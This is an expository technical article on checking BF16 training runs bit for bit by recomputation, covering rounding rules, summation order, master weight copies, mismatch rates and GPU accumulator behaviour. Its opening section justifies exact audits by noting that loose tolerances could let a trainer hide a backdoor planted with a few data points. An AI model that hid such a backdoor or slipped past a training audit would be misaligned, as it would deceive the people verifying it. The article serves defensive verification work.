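# Bit-exact reproducibility of neural network training in BF16 with round-to-nearest-even

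## BF16 training and the idea of checking it by recomputation

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, over many thousands of steps. Each step measures how far the network's outputs on a batch of data are from the right ones, then changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. The party running this process, the trainer, periodically saves its progress in files called checkpoints. Bit-exact reproducibility means that a second party who starts from the same checkpoint and repeats the same work gets the same numbers, down to the last bit.

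Suppose a trainer publishes two successive checkpoints and the data and code that lead from the first to the second. An auditor loads the first checkpoint, reruns the step and compares the result with the second checkpoint bit by bit. If every bit matches, the auditor has strong evidence that the declared data and code produced the published result. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the trainer may have done something undeclared, or both parties may have done the same thing on machines that rounded differently.

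An auditor could accept results that are only close, but this gives a dishonest trainer room to cheat. *Open-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026), a report on a language model that the company Gensyn trained so that outsiders could audit it, argues that approximate checks may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can plant with only a few data points. A tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences might also let a backdoor through. The comparison also has to cover the whole training state: the weights, the optimizer's stored values, the position in the data and the state of the random-number generators.

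### The two number formats

Most large models are now trained using a mixture of BF16, which takes 16 bits per number, and FP32, which takes 32. Both store a sign, an exponent that sets the scale, and a fraction that sets the position within that scale.

| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Stored fraction bits | Significant bits | Gap just above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 2⁻⁷ = 0.0078125 |
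| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 24 | 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012 |

For ordinary numbers the value is

(−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + F/2ᵖ)

where s is the sign bit, E is the exponent field read as an integer from 1 to 254, F is the fraction field read as an integer, and p is 7 for BF16 and 23 for FP32. The leading 1 takes up no storage, which is why seven stored bits give eight significant ones. The BF16 number nearest to π has E = 128 and F = 73, so its value is 2 × (1 + 73/128) = 3.140625. The gap between neighbours, one unit in the last place or ulp, doubles at every power of two, so between 2 and 4 the BF16 numbers are 2⁻⁶ apart.

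BF16 and FP32 have exponent fields of the same size, so a BF16 number is an FP32 number with its lower 16 bits cut off. Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues (2019), in *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training*, valued BF16 for sharing FP32's range. The older 16-bit format FP16 has only five exponent bits and cannot represent many small gradients, so training with it requires scaling the loss up and the gradients back down. In the paper's experiments, BF16 matched FP32 accuracy with no change of settings.

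Converting BF16 to FP32 loses nothing because the hardware just appends sixteen zero bits. Converting FP32 to BF16 requires a rounding rule, usually round-to-nearest-even (RNE). For example, 1.005 lies between the BF16 neighbours 1 and 1.0078125. It is above their midpoint, 1.00390625, so RNE rounds it up to 1.0078125. FP32 can represent the midpoint itself exactly, and rounding it is a tie. RNE breaks ties by choosing the neighbour whose last fraction bit is 0, so 1.00390625 rounds down to 1. The next tie up, 1.01171875, lies between 1.0078125 (fraction 0000001) and 1.015625 (fraction 0000010), so it rounds up to 1.015625. Ties therefore round up about as often as down.

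Adjacent BF16 numbers are 65,536 FP32 steps apart, and the rounding boundary is halfway between them. Two FP32 totals that differ only in their last bits therefore usually round to the same BF16 number, but they round to different ones if a boundary separates them.

An auditor needs to know how ties are rounded, as well as that rounding is to nearest. *Stochastic Rounding for LLM Training* (Ozkara, Yu and Park, 2025) defines nearest rounding as Δ⌊x/Δ + ½⌋, where Δ is the gap between adjacent representable numbers. This formula rounds every positive tie up, so 1.00390625 becomes 1.0078125 where RNE gives 1. The difference doesn't affect the paper's accuracy analysis, but an auditor who coded the formula literally would get some bits wrong. Truncation, which drops the lower bits, would turn 1.005 into 1, whereas nearest rounding gives 1.0078125. Kalamkar and colleagues used either truncation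 or nearest rounding in their experiments on recommendation models, and an auditor could not tell which from accuracy alone.

### One training step, stage by stage

The forward pass runs the batch through the network. Most of the arithmetic is general matrix multiplication (GEMM), in which every output is a dot product, the sum of the products of pairs of numbers. In the standard flow described by Kalamkar and colleagues, the weights and activations (the values passed between layers) enter as BF16, an FP32 accumulator holds the running sum, and the finished sum is converted back to BF16 before the next layer uses it. Normalization layers, the softmax function and the loss usually run in FP32 because they also contain long sums.

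Even with an FP32 accumulator, some GPUs, the processors that do most AI training, may reduce a few intermediate sums to 16 bits for speed, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). PyTorch, the most widely used training framework, allows this for BF16 unless the user switches it off.

The backward pass works from the loss back to the first layer and computes gradients, which measure how the loss changes with each value. Every linear layer needs two more GEMMs, one for the gradient with respect to its input, which the preceding layer uses, and one for the gradient with respect to its weights. These GEMMs also take BF16 inputs and accumulate in FP32.

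In a large run, each device processes only part of the batch, so the devices must add their gradients together. Recipes differ in the precision they use for this step. According to Ozkara and colleagues, mixed-precision training typically communicates gradients in FP32. *SlideDP* (2026), a system for fine-tuning across several GPUs, lists gradients at 16 bits.

The optimizer finally turns the summed gradient g into a change of each weight w. The common choice, AdamW, keeps a running average m of the gradient and another, v, of its square:

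m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η · (m̂ / (√v̂ + ε) + λw)

Here η is the learning rate, λ sets how strongly weights shrink towards zero, ε prevents division by zero, β₁ and β₂ set how slowly the averages move, and m̂ and v̂ are m and v corrected for starting at zero. This arithmetic normally happens in FP32.

| Stage | Usually BF16 | Usually FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | Weights as the GEMMs read them, activations | Accumulators, normalization, softmax, loss |
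| Backward pass | Gradients passing between layers | Accumulators |
| Gradient sum across devices | Gradients, in some recipes | Gradients, in others |
| Optimizer update | The copy of the weights for the next step | m, v, the update itself, often a master copy of the weights |

Individual models depart from this table. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a run that used mainly BF16 weights and activations but computed the entire residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, in FP32. The final projection onto the vocabulary ran in BF16 during pretraining and in FP32 during reinforcement learning. To recompute a run described as "trained in BF16", an auditor therefore also needs to know the format of every tensor and the exact places where values change format.

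### With and without a master copy

How the weights are stored between steps matters most for an audit. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos et al., 2017) introduced the now standard method for FP16, which keeps a master copy of the weights in FP32, applies the updates to that copy, and makes a new 16-bit copy for each forward and backward pass. A Mandarin speech model trained this way matched FP32 training, but lost 80% of its accuracy in relative terms when trained without the master copy.

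For example, the next BF16 number above 0.5 is about 0.0039 away. Adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.5 falls far short of the halfway point, so RNE returns 0.5. If the weight is stored only in BF16, repeated updates of this size are all lost. An FP32 master copy accumulates them, and after twenty updates the total crosses the halfway point and the BF16 copy changes.

Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured how often this happens in models that control robots. BF16 loses every update smaller than 1/512 of the weight, and some up to 1/256. In runs without an fp32 master copy, regular checks found that at least 79% of the updates to BF16 weights were erased, while the training loss kept falling normally. For one model at its default learning rate, adding the copy raised success on a set of simulated tasks from 89.0% to 97.7%.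 Singh also found that 9 of 12 open codebases in the field had a default or documented recipe without the copy, so an auditor cannot assume that one exists.

In language-model pretraining the master copy is the norm. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) calls mixed precision almost universal there, and *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) notes that the master copy is typically still FP32 even where the computation uses BF16. The optimizer's averages vary more: *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) offers BF16 storage for them, which halves their memory. Some recent work tries to do without FP32 weights altogether. Ozkara and colleagues replace RNE in the weight update with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random with odds that make the average come out right. *M+Adam* (2026) changes the optimizer instead,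 at the price of a third stored value per weight. Open-1B also has BF16 weights and no master copy, though it keeps m and v in FP32, does the whole update in FP32 and rounds once at the end. (Its main matrix products use 8-bit integers, so it is not a pure BF16 run.)

These choices determine how many bits the auditor has to match. According to SlideDP, the usual recipe stores 16 bytes for each weight: two for the BF16 weight, two for its gradient, four for the master copy and eight for m and v. Twelve of those bytes hold FP32 values, and rounding to BF16 never removes small differences from them. If the auditor's gradient differs slightly from the trainer's, the master weight can differ in its last bits while the BF16 copy is identical, and the difference may not appear in the BF16 copy until many steps later. Where the weights exist only in BF16, rounding at the end of the step removes most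 such differences from the weights, but m and v still carry them if they are kept in FP32. Comparing only the BF16 weights is therefore a weaker test than comparing the full training state.

### Why the order of addition matters

The differences come from rounding in addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant decimal digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. From left to right, 1.00 + 0.004 = 1.004, which rounds to 1.00, and adding the second 0.004 gives 1.00 again. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 = 1.008, which rounds to 1.01. The totals differ even though the inputs are the same and every addition is correctly rounded. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning (a + b) + c need not equal a + (b + c).

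Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition, and GPUs do not add in one fixed order. A dot product in a large model has thousands of terms, and a GPU computes it faster by splitting them into groups, summing the groups in parallel and combining the partial sums. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which presents a system for making training results independent of how sums are split, describes what determines the split. Within a GPU, it depends on the kernel (a small program for one operation) and the sizes of the matrices, and automatic tuning may select a different kernel. Across GPUs, some layouts divide single dot products among devices and others divide the batch, and the communication library combines the pieces in a way that depends on message size, number of GPUs and network shape. Some kernels also use atomic addition, in which parallel threads add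 into shared memory in whatever order they arrive.

Even a change that looks irrelevant can alter the order of operations. For example, PyTorch's documentation warns that multiplying a batch of matrices and taking the first result might not give the same bits as multiplying the first pair alone.

### Three separate demands

"Reproducible" can mean three things here, and the sources use different terms for them. Run-to-run determinism means that the same program produces the same bits each time it runs on the same kind of machine in the same layout. It requires doing the operations in the same order every time, whatever that order is, so atomic addition breaks it.

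Layout invariance means getting the same bits when the number of devices or the division of work changes. A program can be repeatable without being layout-invariant, as Rhyner and colleagues showed. They had a language model answer 32 questions in BF16 with deterministic settings, always choosing the most likely next token. Repeating the run reproduced every answer. Processing the questions in batches of four instead of one at a time left only 29 answers unchanged, and spreading those batches over four GPUs left 25 unchanged.

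Cross-hardware reproducibility means getting the same bits on different chip models or chips from different vendors. For ordinary rounded sums, the chips must add numbers in the same order, but that may not be enough because their matrix units can also round differently. In Singh's experiments, retraining one model with the same seed on a different NVIDIA card changed its success rate from 52.2% to 48.2%, about as much as a new seed would. When Singh retrained six other models on the same type of card, each had the same outcome as before in at least 498 of its 500 test attempts. Singh compared the models' behaviour rather than their bits, and the cross-card result comes from a single pair of runs.

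Meeting one of the three demands does not guarantee meeting the others. Kernels that give one answer for every layout on NVIDIA chips may give another on AMD chips. Conversely, an auditor with a single GPU can check a cluster's work without layout invariance. In Donaghy and colleagues' method, the auditor's machine does each device's share in turn and adds the partial sums in the cluster's order. This requires arithmetic that agrees between the auditor's chip and the cluster's chips. An auditor who can rent the same hardware as the trainer, in the same layout, needs only run-to-run determinism, which is by far the easiest of the three to achieve.

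### What else has to match

Perfect arithmetic on different inputs proves nothing, so several things outside the arithmetic have to agree as well.

- The data and their order. In conventional data loaders the number of parallel workers affects which examples land in which batch. Donaghy and colleagues avoid this by defining one fixed stream of text windows for the whole run and only then dealing the windows out to devices. A restart also needs the exact position in the stream, including any partly filled window.
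- Random numbers. Training may draw them to initialize weights, to switch off parts of the network at random (dropout) or to round stochastically. A shared seed is not enough: Donaghy and colleagues point out that a processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU turn the same seed into three different sequences. Their remedy is a generator that computes each value directly from the seed and a position number. Stochastic rounding adds a further condition, since Ozkara and colleagues had to give every device the same random state for the update to keep the copies of the model from drifting apart.
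- Software versions. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) promises no identical results across releases, individual code changes or platforms. AMD's *Determinism and reproducibility*, a guide for training on that company's GPUs, tells users to fix the container image, the version of the GPU software and the exact revision of the training framework, and to log the full configuration.
- Automatic tuning. One NVIDIA library can time several convolution algorithms and keep the fastest. PyTorch warns that noise in the timings can change the winner between runs on the same machine, so the auditor has to disable the feature or know which algorithm won.
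- The definition of the step itself. Rhyner and colleagues include the masks that hide some tokens from others, the number by which the loss is divided, and the points at which values round. If the trainer averages the loss over all tokens in the batch and the auditor averages it device by device, the two can compute different gradients before any rounding error enters.

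## One BF16 result computed in two orders

Even if the trainer and the auditor agree on the data, the random numbers, the software and the definition of the step, their machines may add numbers in different orders. The final rounding to BF16 usually removes the resulting difference, but not always, as a sum of four numbers can show.

### A sum of four terms

BF16 inputs can produce a dot product whose four products are 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴ and 2⁻²⁴; for example, 2⁻²⁴ is 2⁻¹² × 2⁻¹². The multiplications are exact in FP32, so only the additions round. *DTX* (2026), a design for a training accelerator, explains that the product of two 8-bit significands needs at most 16 bits and that FP32 has room for 24.

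Just above 1, FP32 numbers are 2⁻²³ apart, so 2⁻²⁴ is exactly half a step. Adding from left to right goes as follows:

1. 1 + 2⁻⁸ = 1.00390625, with no rounding.
2. Adding 2⁻²⁴ lands halfway between 1 + 2⁻⁸ and the next FP32 number. The last fraction bit of 1 + 2⁻⁸ is 0, so RNE returns 1 + 2⁻⁸ and the small term disappears.
3. The other 2⁻²⁴ disappears in the same way, which leaves an FP32 total of 1 + 2⁻⁸.
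4. This total is the tie between 1 and 1.0078125, which RNE rounds down to 1.

Adding the small terms first gives a different answer:

1. 2⁻²⁴ + 2⁻²⁴ = 2⁻²³, with no rounding.
2. Adding 2⁻⁸ and then 1 gives 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻²³, again with no rounding.
3. This total is one FP32 step above the boundary, so RNE returns 1.0078125.

The FP32 totals differ by about one part in eight million, and the BF16 results by one part in 128.

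With 2⁻⁹ in place of 2⁻⁸, the FP32 totals still differ by one step, but both are well below the rounding boundary, so they round to 1. The rounding direction depends on the lower 16 bits of the FP32 number, which BF16 drops. If those bits, read as an integer, are below 32,768, the number rounds down. If they are above 32,768, it rounds up, and exactly 32,768 is a tie.

| Terms | Order | FP32 total | Lower 16 bits | BF16 result |
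|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ | Left to right | 1 + 2⁻⁸ | 32,768 | 1 |
| 1, 2⁻⁸, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ | Small terms first | 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻²³ | 32,769 | 1.0078125 |
| 1, 2⁻⁹, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ | Left to right | 1 + 2⁻⁹ | 16,384 | 1 |
| 1, 2⁻⁹, 2⁻²⁴, 2⁻²⁴ | Small terms first | 1 + 2⁻⁹ + 2⁻²³ | 16,385 | 1 |

Real hardware loses half-steps like these. In *Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an AMD MI210 GPU added two products, each equal to 2⁻²⁴, to an accumulator holding 1. The result was 1 + 2⁻²³ when the products were adjacent in the instruction's input, and 1 when they were eight places apart.

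Changing the order of addition can also move a sum of ordinary-looking numbers across a rounding boundary. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives two examples of FP32 totals rounded to FP16. Adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in two orders gives different FP32 totals that round to the same FP16 number. Adding 10.02, about 13.1628 and 0.2 in two orders gives totals that round to neighbouring FP16 numbers, 23.390625 and 23.375. The paper's remedy is to have the trainer record which way it rounded. Results can also differ this way in BF16. *UE5M3 FP4 Block Scaling for Stable Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a matrix product that NVIDIA's library computed as 0.1630859375 and a software check computed as 0.162109375, one BF16 step apart.

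### How often two totals round differently

One BF16 ulp spans 2¹⁶ = 65,536 FP32 ulps and contains one rounding boundary. Suppose the trainer's and the auditor's FP32 totals differ by d FP32 ulps, with d no larger than 65,536. They round to different BF16 numbers if a boundary lies between them. If the lower total is equally likely to be at any of the 65,536 positions within a BF16 ulp, then d of those positions put the boundary inside the gap, so

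P(different BF16 results) = d / 65,536

Ties do not change this. RNE rounds every tie to the even neighbour, so 65,537 FP32 values round to each even BF16 number and 65,535 to each odd one, but there is still one rounding boundary per ulp. Powers of two do not change it either. *Steepest Paths First* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, notes that BF16 numbers are 2⁻⁷ apart just above 1 and 2⁻⁸ apart just below it. FP32 spacing halves at the same point, so the ratio of the two spacings remains 65,536.

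For a layer that produces 2,048 features for each of 16,384 tokens, there are 33,554,432 outputs. If every FP32 total differs by one ulp, the expected number of differing BF16 outputs is

33,554,432 × 1 / 65,536 = 512

More than 99.998% of the outputs match, which is excellent agreement for most purposes but fails a bit-exact audit. If the mismatches were independent, the chance of having none would be about e⁻⁵¹², or 10⁻²²². The expected number of mismatches in this single matrix would fall below one only if the average d were below 1/512, which means that nearly all the FP32 totals would have to agree exactly before rounding.

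The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- Both parties start from identical BF16 inputs. This holds for the first operation that they compute differently. After one output has changed, later operations have different inputs and d can be far larger.
- The machine rounds to BF16 once, after it has finished the sum.
- The lower 16 bits take all values equally often, whatever d is. Long sums of varied terms come close to this, but sums dominated by one product do not. A product of two BF16 numbers has at most 16 significant bits, and if the significands are spread evenly it lands exactly on a BF16 tie roughly one time in 50. A few tiny terms added in a different order can then decide the result, as in the worked sum.
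- Every output has the same d. If d varies, the average of its absolute value takes its place, as long as the individual gaps stay below 65,536. The expected count does not require the mismatches to be independent, although the 10⁻²²² does.

The differences vary in size. *QUADS* (2026), a paper on low-precision reinforcement learning, compared the BF16 activations of a training program and an inference program on identical inputs. Even in an early layer, certain channels had consistently larger differences than others. An average d can therefore predict the total number of mismatches but be far off for a particular channel.

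### How cancellation enlarges the gap

The number d is measured in steps between adjacent BF16 values near the final result, but the size of each rounding error depends on the partial sum being rounded. If large terms cancel and leave a much smaller result, an error of one step in a partial sum becomes many steps in the result.

The FP32 sum of 64, 2⁻¹⁸, 2⁻¹⁸ and −63 depends on the order of addition. Just above 64, FP32 numbers are 2⁻¹⁷ apart, so each small term is half a step. Adding from left to right rounds both small terms away, and 64 − 63 leaves 1. If the machine adds the small terms to each other first, it gets 64 + 2⁻¹⁷, and subtracting 63 leaves 1 + 2⁻¹⁷. The two totals are one FP32 step apart before the subtraction, but the same distance is 64 steps near 1. If the lower bits are evenly spread, a gap of 64 steps changes the BF16 result in about one of every 1,024 outputs. If all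 33.5 million outputs had this gap, about 32,800 would differ.

With −64 in place of −63, the two orders give 0 and 2⁻¹⁷. BF16 can represent both exactly, so rounding preserves the difference. Outputs near zero are therefore the most likely to differ between orders, and gradients contain many of them.

Longer sums also tend to have larger gaps. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues, 2024) compared 64-bit sums computed in a fixed order with sums computed in whatever order GPU threads arrived. For terms between 0 and 10, the largest relative difference grew with the square root of the number of terms. It grew faster for terms drawn from a normal distribution centered on zero, where positive and negative terms cancel. The differences did not always follow a bell curve, so an auditor cannot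 safely derive a maximum d from a measured standard deviation.

### Rare large errors in place of common small ones

Rounding to BF16 might seem to shrink the disagreement, but under this model it leaves the average unchanged. Before rounding, the totals differ by d FP32 ulps. Afterwards they differ by 65,536 FP32 ulps with probability d/65,536 and by nothing otherwise, so the average is

65,536 × d / 65,536 = d

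Rounding replaces a small error in every output with a large error in a few, so the root-mean-square difference, which gives large errors more weight, rises from d to 256√d.

FP16 stores ten fraction bits, so one FP16 ulp is 2¹³ = 8,192 FP32 ulps. Mismatches are therefore eight times as frequent as in BF16 and one eighth the size.

| With d = 1 in every output | BF16 | FP16 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mismatch | 1 in 65,536 | 1 in 8,192 |
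| Expected mismatches in 33.5 million outputs | 512 | 4,096 |
| Size of a mismatch just above 1 | 0.0078 | 0.00098 |
| Average difference, in FP32 ulps | 1 | 1 |
| Root-mean-square difference, in FP32 ulps | 256 | 91 |

For counting matching bits after one operation, BF16 is the better format. FP16 is better for keeping the individual errors small.

### Measured mismatch rates

Measurements of FP32 totals give an idea of d. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compares seven matrix products across three NVIDIA GPUs, using FP32 arithmetic and NVIDIA's own library. When two GPUs disagreed on a product, 88% to 99% of its outputs differed. The largest differences ranged from 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.9 × 10⁻⁶ of the size of the outputs, or about 2 to 80 FP32 ulps for an output of that size. A gap of 80 ulps would give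 a BF16 mismatch about once in 800 outputs, and most gaps are smaller.

Fuadi and colleagues similarly compared an NVIDIA A100 with an AMD MI210, this time using BF16 inputs and the GPUs' matrix units. Of 15,552 FP32 outputs in one small layer, 14,738 differed. If the differences averaged one FP32 ulp, there would be about a one-in-five chance of any mismatch in the matrix after rounding to BF16. If they averaged ten ulps, about two mismatches would be expected. When both GPUs instead added the products one at a time in the same order, without the matrix units, all 15,552 outputs matched.

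A small experiment in *On the Structure of Floating-Point Noise in Batch-Invariant GPU Matrix Multiplication* (Yashwanth, 2025) gives a rough check on the estimate. Yashwanth multiplied random vectors by random matrices, once alone and once as part of a batch of 16. The root-mean-square difference was 0.00117 in BF16 and 0.000532 in FP16, a ratio of 2.2, compared with 2.8 in the table above. If the inputs were standard normal numbers, a typical output of these 512-term sums is about 23, where the BF16 step is 0.125 and the FP16 step is about 0.0156. The measured differences then correspond to one mismatch in about 11,000 outputs for BF16 and one in about 860 for FP16. Putting these rates into the formula gives d ≈ 6 for BF16 and d ≈ 10 for FP16. The two formats give similar gaps despite their very different mismatch rates, which supports the model. However, the calculation depends on a guess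 about the inputs, because the paper describes them only as "randomly initialized".

Yashwanth also concluded that errors in different outputs are strongly correlated, which would undermine any calculation that treats them as independent. The evidence for this is weak because the measure adds up the absolute values of all estimated correlations, which are above zero by chance even when the errors are independent. With 10,000 trials and 1,024 outputs, independent, normally distributed errors would score about 0.9, whereas the experiment scored 0.09 for BF16 and 0.47 for FP16.

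Mismatches are far more common in the outputs of whole models than in those of single operations, where the rate is one in thousands, because each mismatch changes the inputs of everything after it. Fuadi and colleagues ran Jais, an 8-billion-parameter model, on both GPUs and found that only 9.26% of its final BF16 outputs had the same bits. For three other models, the share was between 5.6% and 14.2%. When Cooper and colleagues kept the same GPU and changed only which requests shared a batch, the gap between a model's top two tokens was bit-identical at 95% to 99% of positions.

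Across a whole model, the average difference is smaller in FP16 than in BF16, although for a single operation it should be the same in both formats. *Relax* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning system, compared the log-probabilities that a training program and an inference program gave to the same tokens. The average difference was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, 7.7 times smaller. Over entire responses, *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) found a mismatch about 24 times smaller in FP16. FP16 probably has this advantage because nearly every value differs after many layers, and the typical difference is then set by the format's step, which is eight times smaller in FP16.

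Greater precision on the auditor's side alone does little to reduce mismatches. When Fuadi and colleagues switched the AMD GPU to FP32 arithmetic and left the NVIDIA reference in BF16, the share of identical Jais outputs rose only from 9.26% to 11.24%. The auditor's values were more accurate but were no longer rounded where the reference's were. If both parties use more precision, the risk of a mismatch shrinks but does not vanish, because halving d in the formula halves the mismatches. Cooper and colleagues saw the same proportionality in the tokens that models chose, where ten times more precision gave about ten times fewer changes.

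### Truncation, ties and stochastic rounding

If both parties truncate instead of rounding with RNE, there is still one boundary per BF16 ulp, so evenly spread totals mismatch just as often. But the boundaries lie on the BF16 numbers themselves instead of halfway between them, and many sums should equal a BF16 number exactly.

For example, the exact sum of 1, 2⁻²⁴ and −2⁻²⁴ is 1. If the two small terms are added first, they cancel and the FP32 total is 1. If the terms are added from left to right, 1 + 2⁻²⁴ is a tie that rounds to 1, and subtracting 2⁻²⁴ then gives 1 − 2⁻²⁴, the next FP32 number below 1. Converting the two totals to BF16 gives 1 for both with RNE, but 1 and 0.99609375 with truncation. Truncation is most sensitive to summation order when the exact sum is a BF16 number, such as 1, because an FP32 total even slightly closer to zero truncates to a different BF16 number.

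Truncation still matters because some GPUs use it inside the matrix unit, before any conversion to BF16. *Hawkeye* (2026) found that NVIDIA's Ampere and Hopper chips round the accumulated total towards zero, while *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) found that AMD's first CDNA generation uses RNE for the final rounding.

A difference in tie rules matters less often, but it can cause mismatches even when the FP32 totals agree. If the lower bits are evenly distributed, one total in 65,536 is an exact tie. RNE rounds half of these ties up, so an auditor who rounds every tie up gets a different result for one output in 131,072, or 256 of the 33.5 million.

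An auditor who computes sums too accurately can run into the same problem. Suppose the exact sum is 1 + 2⁻⁸ + 2⁻³⁰. Rounding it directly to BF16 gives 1.0078125, because the sum is above the halfway point. Rounding it first to FP32 removes the 2⁻³⁰ and leaves a tie, which then rounds to 1. *Formally Verified Synthesizable Floating-Point Data Types in ARCH HDL* (2026), on a language for designing chips, reports this effect in a unit that computes in FP32 and then converts to BF16. A small fraction of the unit's results differ by one ulp from those of direct rounding. To prevent ambiguity, Rhyner and colleagues define the correct BF16 output as the exact sum rounded to FP32 and then to BF16.

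One way to do stochastic rounding is to add a random integer between 0 and 65,535 to the lower 16 bits and then truncate. If those bits hold the value L, the addition carries into the upper bits with probability L/65,536, which rounds the result up. Two parties who use the same random integer share one randomly placed rounding boundary. The chance of a mismatch is again d/65,536, but this result no longer depends on the data being evenly spread.

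The parties disagree on about a third of all outputs when they use different random integers, even if their FP32 totals are identical. They need random bits that both can regenerate, for instance from Donaghy and colleagues' position-based generator, and they must agree on how many bits to draw. *Probabilistic Error Analysis of Limited-Precision Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that about three random bits were enough for good accuracy in one method of summing numbers in BF16. A designer might reasonably choose three to save hardware, and an auditor who assumed 16 would then get different results.

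The following table shows the cost of using the wrong rule, assuming identical FP32 totals and evenly spread lower bits.

| Trainer's rule | Auditor's rule | Share of outputs that differ | Out of 33.5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNE | RNE | None | 0 |
| RNE | Nearest, ties up | 1 in 131,072 | 256 |
| RNE | Stochastic | 1 in 4 | 8.4 million |
| Stochastic | Stochastic, other random bits | 1 in 3 | 11.2 million |
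| RNE | Truncation | 1 in 2 | 16.8 million |

### When partial sums are also in BF16

The estimate is very different if the machine rounds to BF16 before the sum is complete. This can happen in a split-K matrix product, where groups of threads sum parts of the same dot product. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the arithmetic of NVIDIA's closed matrix library and distinguishes three arrangements. The kernel can store and merge the partial sums in FP32, store them in the output format and merge them in FP32, or use the output format for both. With BF16 outputs, only the first avoids rounding the partial sums to BF16.

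The sum of 1, 2⁻⁸ and 2⁻⁸ is exactly 1.0078125 in FP32 in every order, so d is zero, and BF16 can represent this value. If the partial sums are rounded to BF16, however, the result depends on the grouping. When one group contains 1 and 2⁻⁸ and the other contains the remaining 2⁻⁸, the first partial sum is a tie and rounds to 1. Adding the remaining 2⁻⁸ produces the same tie, so the final result is also 1. When one group contains only 1 and the other contains both 2⁻⁸ terms, the partial sums are 1 and 2⁻⁷, and the result is 1.0078125.

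Rounding a partial sum to BF16 changes it by a quarter of a BF16 ulp on average, which is 16,384 FP32 ulps. Suppose the trainer's kernel rounds one partial sum about as large as the final result, and the auditor's kernel rounds none. The formula then gives a mismatch in one of every four outputs. In the example layer, that is 8.4 million mismatches, compared with 512 when only the FP32 summation order differs.

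PyTorch permits such partial sums by default through the setting `torch.backends.cuda.matmul.allow_bf16_reduced_precision_reduction`. Setting it to `False` keeps the partial sums in FP32 but still allows split-K, so the order of addition can vary. Setting it to `(False, False)` also disables split-K. Under the default, whether a particular product uses reduced-precision partial sums depends on the GPU and the kernel, so two parties with the same setting can still round different partial sums.

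In *From Tool State to Scientific Action*, Yi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared correctly working GPU implementations on a search for the ten most similar items in a blood-cell dataset. When the setting allowed reduced-precision sums, the implementations returned different top-ten items for 174 queries. When it did not, they returned the same items for every query, but in a different order for two.

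Attention, which combines information from different tokens, can include a similar, easily missed rounding step. A simple implementation rounds its attention weights to BF16 before the next multiplication, whereas fused implementations keep them in FP32. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) found that every final output of the two agreed to within 0.0001 when everything ran in FP32. In BF16, the largest difference per prompt averaged 2.08, and the model's most likely next token changed on 8.0% of prompts.

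The PyTorch setting covers matrix products on one GPU but doesn't affect sums across GPUs. *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (Zhu, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes such sums in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and add up their outputs. Each GPU usually adds its own experts' outputs in FP32, then rounds the partial sum to BF16 to send it. The number of GPUs determines which experts share a GPU, and so which sums are rounded. In a 30-billion-parameter model spread over two to eight GPUs, this rounding made the average error of the combined result 1.25 to 1.44 times as large as it was with a single rounding at the end. An auditor who places the experts differently rounds different sums, even if every earlier matrix product matches bit for bit.

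## What GPU matrix units do inside the accumulator

The final conversion to BF16 uses RNE. The worked sums above also used RNE for every FP32 addition before that conversion, as an ordinary processor does. A GPU's matrix unit, which multiplies small tiles of matrices, adds by different rules that vary from chip to chip.

The vendors do not publish these rules, and matrix units do not follow IEEE 754, the general standard for floating-point arithmetic. Khattak and Mikaitis explain in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) that following the standard would require expensive circuitry to round after every addition. Researchers have had to infer the rules by giving the chips carefully chosen numbers and studying the results.

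### How an NVIDIA matrix unit adds

One instruction multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a tile of accumulators. For each output it computes

d = c + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ

where c is the running total left by the previous instruction. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *MMA-Sim*, describe how NVIDIA's chips do this for ordinary numbers:

1. The unit multiplies each pair exactly, multiplying the significands and adding the exponents.
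2. It finds the largest exponent among the products and c.
3. It shifts every term to the scale of that exponent and drops all bits beyond a fixed number of fraction bits.
4. It adds the shifted terms as integers, which introduces no further error.
5. It converts the sum to FP32 by truncation.

Since step 4 is exact, the order of the terms within one such group does not affect the result, but the choice of which terms share a group does, because the largest term determines how many low bits the others lose.

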